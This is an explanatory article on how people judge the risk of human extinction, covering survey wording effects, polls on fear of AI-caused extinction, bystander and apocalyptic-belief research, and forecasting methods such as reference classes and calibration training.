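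A 2010 review of 277 such experiments found a moderate average effect, but reviews of published work can exaggerate an effect if journals reject studies that find nothing. In a replication published in 2022, 17 laboratories repeated one of the classic experiments with 1,550 participants and found no effect, even where the original researchers had advised on the design. Supporters of the theory objected that some laboratories had tested fewer people than planned. The theory may still be partly right, but it is too uncertain to rely on as an explanation of attitudes to extinction, especially because these experiments reminded people of their own deaths and not of humanity's.

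Many people also seem willing to believe the end is near. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a survey in which nearly a third of 1,409 Americans said the world would end in their lifetime. Those who thought humans would cause the end supported stronger action against global risks, while those who thought God controlled it were less likely to support prevention. Matthew Billet, who led the research, told the German broadcaster DW that such beliefs can help people cope if they think they have a part to play and expect a utopia afterwards.

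People may also fail to act because nobody else is acting. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke entered a room, and 75 percent of people who were alone reported it. Groups of three reported it only 38 percent of the time, compared with the 98 percent expected if each person had acted as they would alone. Yudkowsky thinks people may also see others looking calm about existential risk and conclude that there is no emergency. But the effect has limits. A 2020 study of security-camera recordings found that somebody intervened in about nine out of ten public fights, and more often when more people were present.

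### What the public says when asked

People tend to give low figures when surveys let them type in a number. In the 2018 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1 percent for the next 50 years, 5 percent for 100 years and 20 percent for 500 years. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) also found an American median of 5 percent for this century in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, an earlier version of their study of how much priority people give to prevention. This is close to the experts' 6 percent in the forecasting tournament, but it would be rash to treat one as confirming the other, because five is a convenient round number. A commenter on the 2018 survey similarly suggested that many people type "1%" to mean "very unlikely".

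People's estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. A survey in four countries in 2013 found that about a quarter of people put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50 percent or more, and Reason's *The End is Nigh* gives 30 percent for Americans. In the 2018 survey, only 13 percent gave an answer that high. The 2013 survey had offered a list that paired "1 in 100" with "No chance, almost no chance" and "2 in 10" with "Slight possibility", so a person who thought extinction slightly possible had to choose 20 percent. Answers can also vary when the wording is the same. Spencer Greenberg asked two groups of more than 200 Americans the same question in 2017, and their medians differed by a factor of at least 10,000.

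Polls about AI usually offer words instead of numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a Yahoo and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives results from a Politico survey of 2,064 adults, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives those from a national poll of adults:

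| Poll | When | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov | October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | September 2026 | The risk that AI will destroy humanity is at least moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

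The polls asked different questions, so these figures do not show that fear halved and then more than doubled within a year. Voters in the second poll had to call extinction "likely", whereas Politico respondents could choose "moderate" risk, as 26 percent did, and only 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. A person who puts the chance at 5 percent could reasonably answer no to The Argument and yes to Quinnipiac. Events may also have affected the answers, since both September polls followed widely reported warnings from people who work on AI. Concern has probably grown since 2023. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) discusses a poll from that year in which 46 percent of respondents said they were concerned about extinction from AI, but that poll also worded its question differently.

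People name AI much less often when the question doesn't mention it. In mid-2024, Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked 1,452 people in the United Kingdom to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 58 percent of British adults would name climate change, 42 percent nuclear weapons, 37 percent pandemics and 9 percent AI.

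People who give worried answers also don't always hold the belief strongly. Only 6 percent of the voters in The Argument's poll ranked AI among their two most important issues. Before the supposed Mayan doomsday of December 2012, one person in seven told the polling company Ipsos that the end of the world was near. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) notes that few of them took out large loans they expected never to repay. That is a fair test of someone who claims to be certain, but a poor test of someone who thinks extinction has a 10 percent chance, because she still has a 90 percent chance of needing her savings.

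### What improves these judgements

Higher stakes alone do not make people more accurate. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in China in which rewards worth three months' salary failed to remove a bias. Some other methods have improved accuracy on ordinary questions.

One way to judge how likely extinction is starts from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Psychology students in a 1994 study took 55 days on average to finish their theses, 22 days longer than they had predicted and a week longer than their worst-case predictions. In a related experiment, students who had to connect their prediction with how long earlier tasks had taken were no longer too optimistic. For extinction, there are several possible classes, and they lead to different conclusions. Mammal species die out at a rate of about 1 in 5,600 per century, on the highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite.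 But humans are the only species that can build nuclear weapons, so a class defined by that ability has no other members. Nobody will find out which class suits humanity in time to correct a bad choice.

Breaking a question into parts can also help. Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong found in 1994 that it improved estimates of large and very uncertain quantities, though it could make other estimates worse. They could check this because the quantities had known values. Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked this way, so an analyst who is slightly too hopeful or too gloomy at every step will get the overall probability very wrong without finding out. If a catastrophe requires six steps, for example, giving each a 50 percent chance makes the overall probability 1.6 percent, while giving each an 80 percent chance makes it 26 percent.

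Training has the best evidence behind it. In the forecasting competition that identified the superforecasters, less than an hour of instruction in probability, reference classes and common biases made people's forecasts 6 to 11 percent more accurate over four years. In an earlier experiment, the right answer fell outside people's 98 percent ranges 34 percent of the time. After they saw how often this happened, the rate dropped to 19 percent, still far above the 2 percent it should have been. Both studies used questions whose answers could soon be checked. A forecaster may learn from a hundred elections that her 5 percent estimates should have been 3 percent, but she cannot find out whether the same correction would improve her estimate of human extinction.
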